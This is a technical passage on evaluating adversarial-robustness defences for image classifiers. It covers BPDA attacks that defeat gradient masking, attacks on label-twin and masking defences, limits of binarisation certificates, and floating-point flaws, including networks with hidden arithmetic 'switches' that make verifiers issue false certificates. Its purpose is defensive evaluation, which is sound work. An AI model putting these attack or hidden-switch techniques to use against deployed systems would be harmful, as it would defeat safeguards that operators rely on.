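The smooth approximation gives about 0.12 at x = 0.4 and 0.88 at x = 0.6. Its slope at 0.4 is about 2.1, whereas the slope of true rounding is 0. If a brighter pixel would raise the wrong label's score, the program can use this slope to raise the pixel's value step by step until it passes 0.5 and the real rounded value flips. For a colour vote, an evaluator can split each pixel's vote smoothly between colours according to its hue. The forward pass must still use the real rounding or vote, since the program would otherwise attack a different system. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes made the attack far weaker or useless.

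Thermometer encoding converts each pixel value into a row of 0s and 1s. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to about 8 steps out of 255, but the BPDA attack reduced this to 0%. When thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from a reported 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone. The study examined nine defences from one 2018 conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

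Some warning signs are visible without a new attack. Adversarial examples made for another network had already reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while an attack that used full knowledge of the system left it at 80%, even though more knowledge should not make an attack weaker. Other warning signs are that one large step works better than many small ones, that random search finds adversarial examples the gradient attack missed, or that allowing larger perturbations does not increase the success rate.

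Athalye and colleagues also expect an attack to succeed every time if it can change the input by any amount. That test needs care when the robust feature comes from a separate sensor. If lidar determines the shape and only one label has that shape, no change to the image can alter the output, so the attack fails for a legitimate reason.

Gradients can also disappear by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies networks that classify marks on ballots, often with complete confidence. It traces the resulting zero gradients to limited numerical precision and overcomes them by changing the quantity that the attack optimises.

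### Aiming at the combined decision

An attack with usable gradients can still overestimate robustness if it pursues the wrong objective. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that gives each label a twin. Training steers altered pictures of cats towards the twin of "cat", and the system outputs "cat" if either label has the highest score. A standard attack tries only to lower the original label's score, which pushes the picture towards the twin and leaves the output correct. Under AutoAttack, a widely used suite of standard attacks, one leading defence of this kind had a robust accuracy of 58.61% on CIFAR-10. An attack that lowered both scores reduced it to 29.52%.

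Masking can mislead an evaluator in a similar way. Pushing a red stop sign towards "Speed Limit 45" achieves nothing, because the mask removes that label. The evaluator should instead run two kinds of attack, either of which defeats the system if it succeeds. The first tries to raise a wrong label on the allowed list above the true label, and is run once for each such label. The second tries to change the colour reading so that the true label drops off the list.

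For the consistency check, an attack aimed at a label of another colour has to fool the ordinary classifier and the vote at once. Let a be the amount by which the target label trails the leading other label in the classifier, and b the amount by which the target's colour trails the leading other colour in the vote. The attack succeeds only when both are below zero, so the program can scale them to comparable units and minimise the larger. An attack on the classifier alone reduces a but ignores b, so it overstates robustness.

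An evaluator who runs several attacks should count an image as a failure if any of them succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on 30 of 100 images and another succeeds on a different 30, robust accuracy is at most 40%, although testing with either attack alone would give 70%.

Recent evaluations show that results still depend heavily on the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that AutoAttack succeeded on 52% of CIFAR-100 images and an adaptive attack on more than 85%. It also warns that adaptive attacks can contain bugs, such as one that let the change to an image grow to k times the permitted size over k stages. An evaluator should therefore measure the distance between each final image and the original. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images.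 With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA to account for it.

*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and then reconstruct an image. One seemed robust only because it hid its gradients, but those that produced highly realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy under several versions of BPDA.

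Designing a separate attack for each system takes expert work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to run adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the paper and code for a defence and asked them to write an attack. In the paper's final version, the best combination of models broke 37% of the defences taken from real research code and 87% of those rewritten as exercises. Those models date from 2025 and current ones are much more capable, so an evaluator can now reasonably have an AI agent try to attack the whole system, although a failed attempt would not prove that the system is robust.

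### Binarisation as a test case

Binarisation, which rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, is a good example for this procedure because it has a theorem, an attack experiment and a partial certificate.

Eykholt and colleagues' theorem concerns a finite set P of clean images with known labels. The system replaces each input with the nearest image in P, then applies a linear classifier that correctly classifies all of P. If images in P with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, the system correctly classifies every input within ε of an image in P.

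To see why, let x be an image in P, x′ an altered version within ε of x, and z the image in P nearest to x′. Since z is at least as close to x′ as x is, z is within ε of x′ and therefore within 2ε of x. The separation condition then implies that z and x have the same label. The paper states that the system always recovers x. The system may instead find another image with the same label, but the conclusion still holds.

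With ε = 0.3, the condition requires any two digits with different labels to differ by more than 0.6 in at least one pixel. This is easy to satisfy because one digit usually has ink where the other has none. But for the same reason, a new handwritten digit is usually more than 0.3 from every image in P, even those with its own label, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

The experiment also used a different method, rounding each pixel separately. This is equivalent to finding the nearest of all possible black-and-white images. At ε = 0.3, rounding protects only pixels with values below 0.2 or above 0.8.

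Eykholt and colleagues compared four models under attacks with ε = 0.3:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | BPDA used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.17% | 0% | Not needed |
| Rounding | 98.93% | 74.64% | Not stated |
| Adversarial training | 98.04% | 89.72% | Not needed |
| Rounding and adversarial training | 99.29% | 91% | Yes |

The paper mentions BPDA only for the last model, so hidden gradients might have weakened the attack behind the 74.64% result for rounding alone. However, Chen and colleagues independently attacked rounded networks using BPDA with the same perturbation limit, and measured 75.39% accuracy for a network trained on ordinary digits and 80.91% for one retrained on rounded digits. The 74.64% result is therefore plausible, but it is still an upper bound on accuracy under attack.

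Rounding also made training faster. With rounding, adversarial training reached 90% accuracy under attack in 19 minutes, compared with 273 minutes without it. The attack used for these timings was weaker, with no random restarts.

The gain in robustness comes largely from MNIST's pixels being nearly black and white. The next table gives Chen and colleagues' results for networks retrained on rounded images without adversarial training. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothes.

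| Data | Limit | Levels per colour value | Clean, unrounded | Clean, rounded | Attacked, unrounded | Attacked, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2 | 99.17% | 99.09% | 0% | 80.91% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 2 | 91.18% | 86.44% | 0% | 41.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps of 255 | 16 | 95.01% | 94.22% | 4.20% | 13.84% |
| German road signs | 8 steps of 255 | 8 | 97.35% | 95.39% | 7.83% | 18.47% |

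Colour photographs contain pixel values throughout the range, so many lie close to a rounding threshold. Rounding to 16 levels places the levels 17 steps apart. If the pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 2 steps can move 4/17 of them, or about 24%, to a different level, and a change of 8 steps can move 94%. Coarser rounding moves the thresholds further apart but removes detail. With two levels, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose to 46.44%, but clean accuracy fell to 80.38%.

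Chen and colleagues also computed a certificate for MNIST. For each digit, their program lists every rounded image that a permitted change could produce and checks that the network labels all of them correctly. It stops the check if there are too many images.

| Limit per pixel | Certified correct | Too many to check | Some version mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 1.30% | 2.27% |
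| 0.15 | 69.01% | 29.18% | 1.81% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 74.38% | 0.66% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 95.67% | 0.02% |

In the median digit, an attacker can flip about 47 of the 784 pixels, which allows 2⁴⁷ rounded versions, or about 140 trillion. The program checks at most 34 million at the largest limit. The BPDA attack left about 97% of digits correctly classified at that limit, on what appears to be the same system, an adversarially trained network combined with rounding. The system's robust accuracy is therefore between 4% and 97%, and nearly all of the gap consists of digits that the program could not check.

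Even the 4.31% applies only to the 10,000 test digits. To cover future digits with 99% confidence, the paper reduces it to 4.24%, but this correction is too small. Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper uses, requires subtracting 1.5 percentage points, leaving about 2.8%.

### Certificates and floating-point arithmetic

A guarantee can also fail even when its proof is correct, because proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. Near one million, for example, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.03 to one million and then subtracting one million gives 0.

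Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier whose own calculations are exact and formally verified. The certifier certifies an image at radius ε if the top label's lead over every other label exceeds Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of that lead. Murray found pairs of inputs that contradict its certificates, but for normally trained networks the certified radii in these cases were at most about two millionths. A search of ordinary test images at the usual radii found no false certificates.

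The result was different when an attacker could choose the network's weights. Murray added one million to each value in a late layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it leaves large rounding errors in floating point. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network labelled differently. The same method produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, 7.9% of those issued.

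To account for rounding, Murray computes a limit D on its effect and requires a lead of more than Lε + D. Most of the networks tested lost few certificates as a result. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, but additional measurements before deployment recovered most of it.

The order of additions matters too. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that give wrong answers when a computer adds numbers in certain ways. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so it can act as a hidden switch. One network sensitive to the order of additions was 98.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it handled one at a time. Every verifier in the study missed at least two of the hidden switches.

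Floating-point rounding can also invalidate the guarantees of randomised smoothing. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a classifier that receives false certificates, and gives a corrected procedure. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier certifier that rounded the Lipschitz bound L down to 0 for a network with tiny weights, which would make every radius look safe.

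The evidence suggests that rounding errors are a minor risk for a manufacturer that trains its own network. They matter more if the weights come from someone else. In both cases, the evaluator should test the exact software, hardware, numerical precision and batch size that the product will use. Simple robust features can avoid rounding errors, because a program can compare 8-bit pixel values with a threshold and count colour votes in whole numbers.
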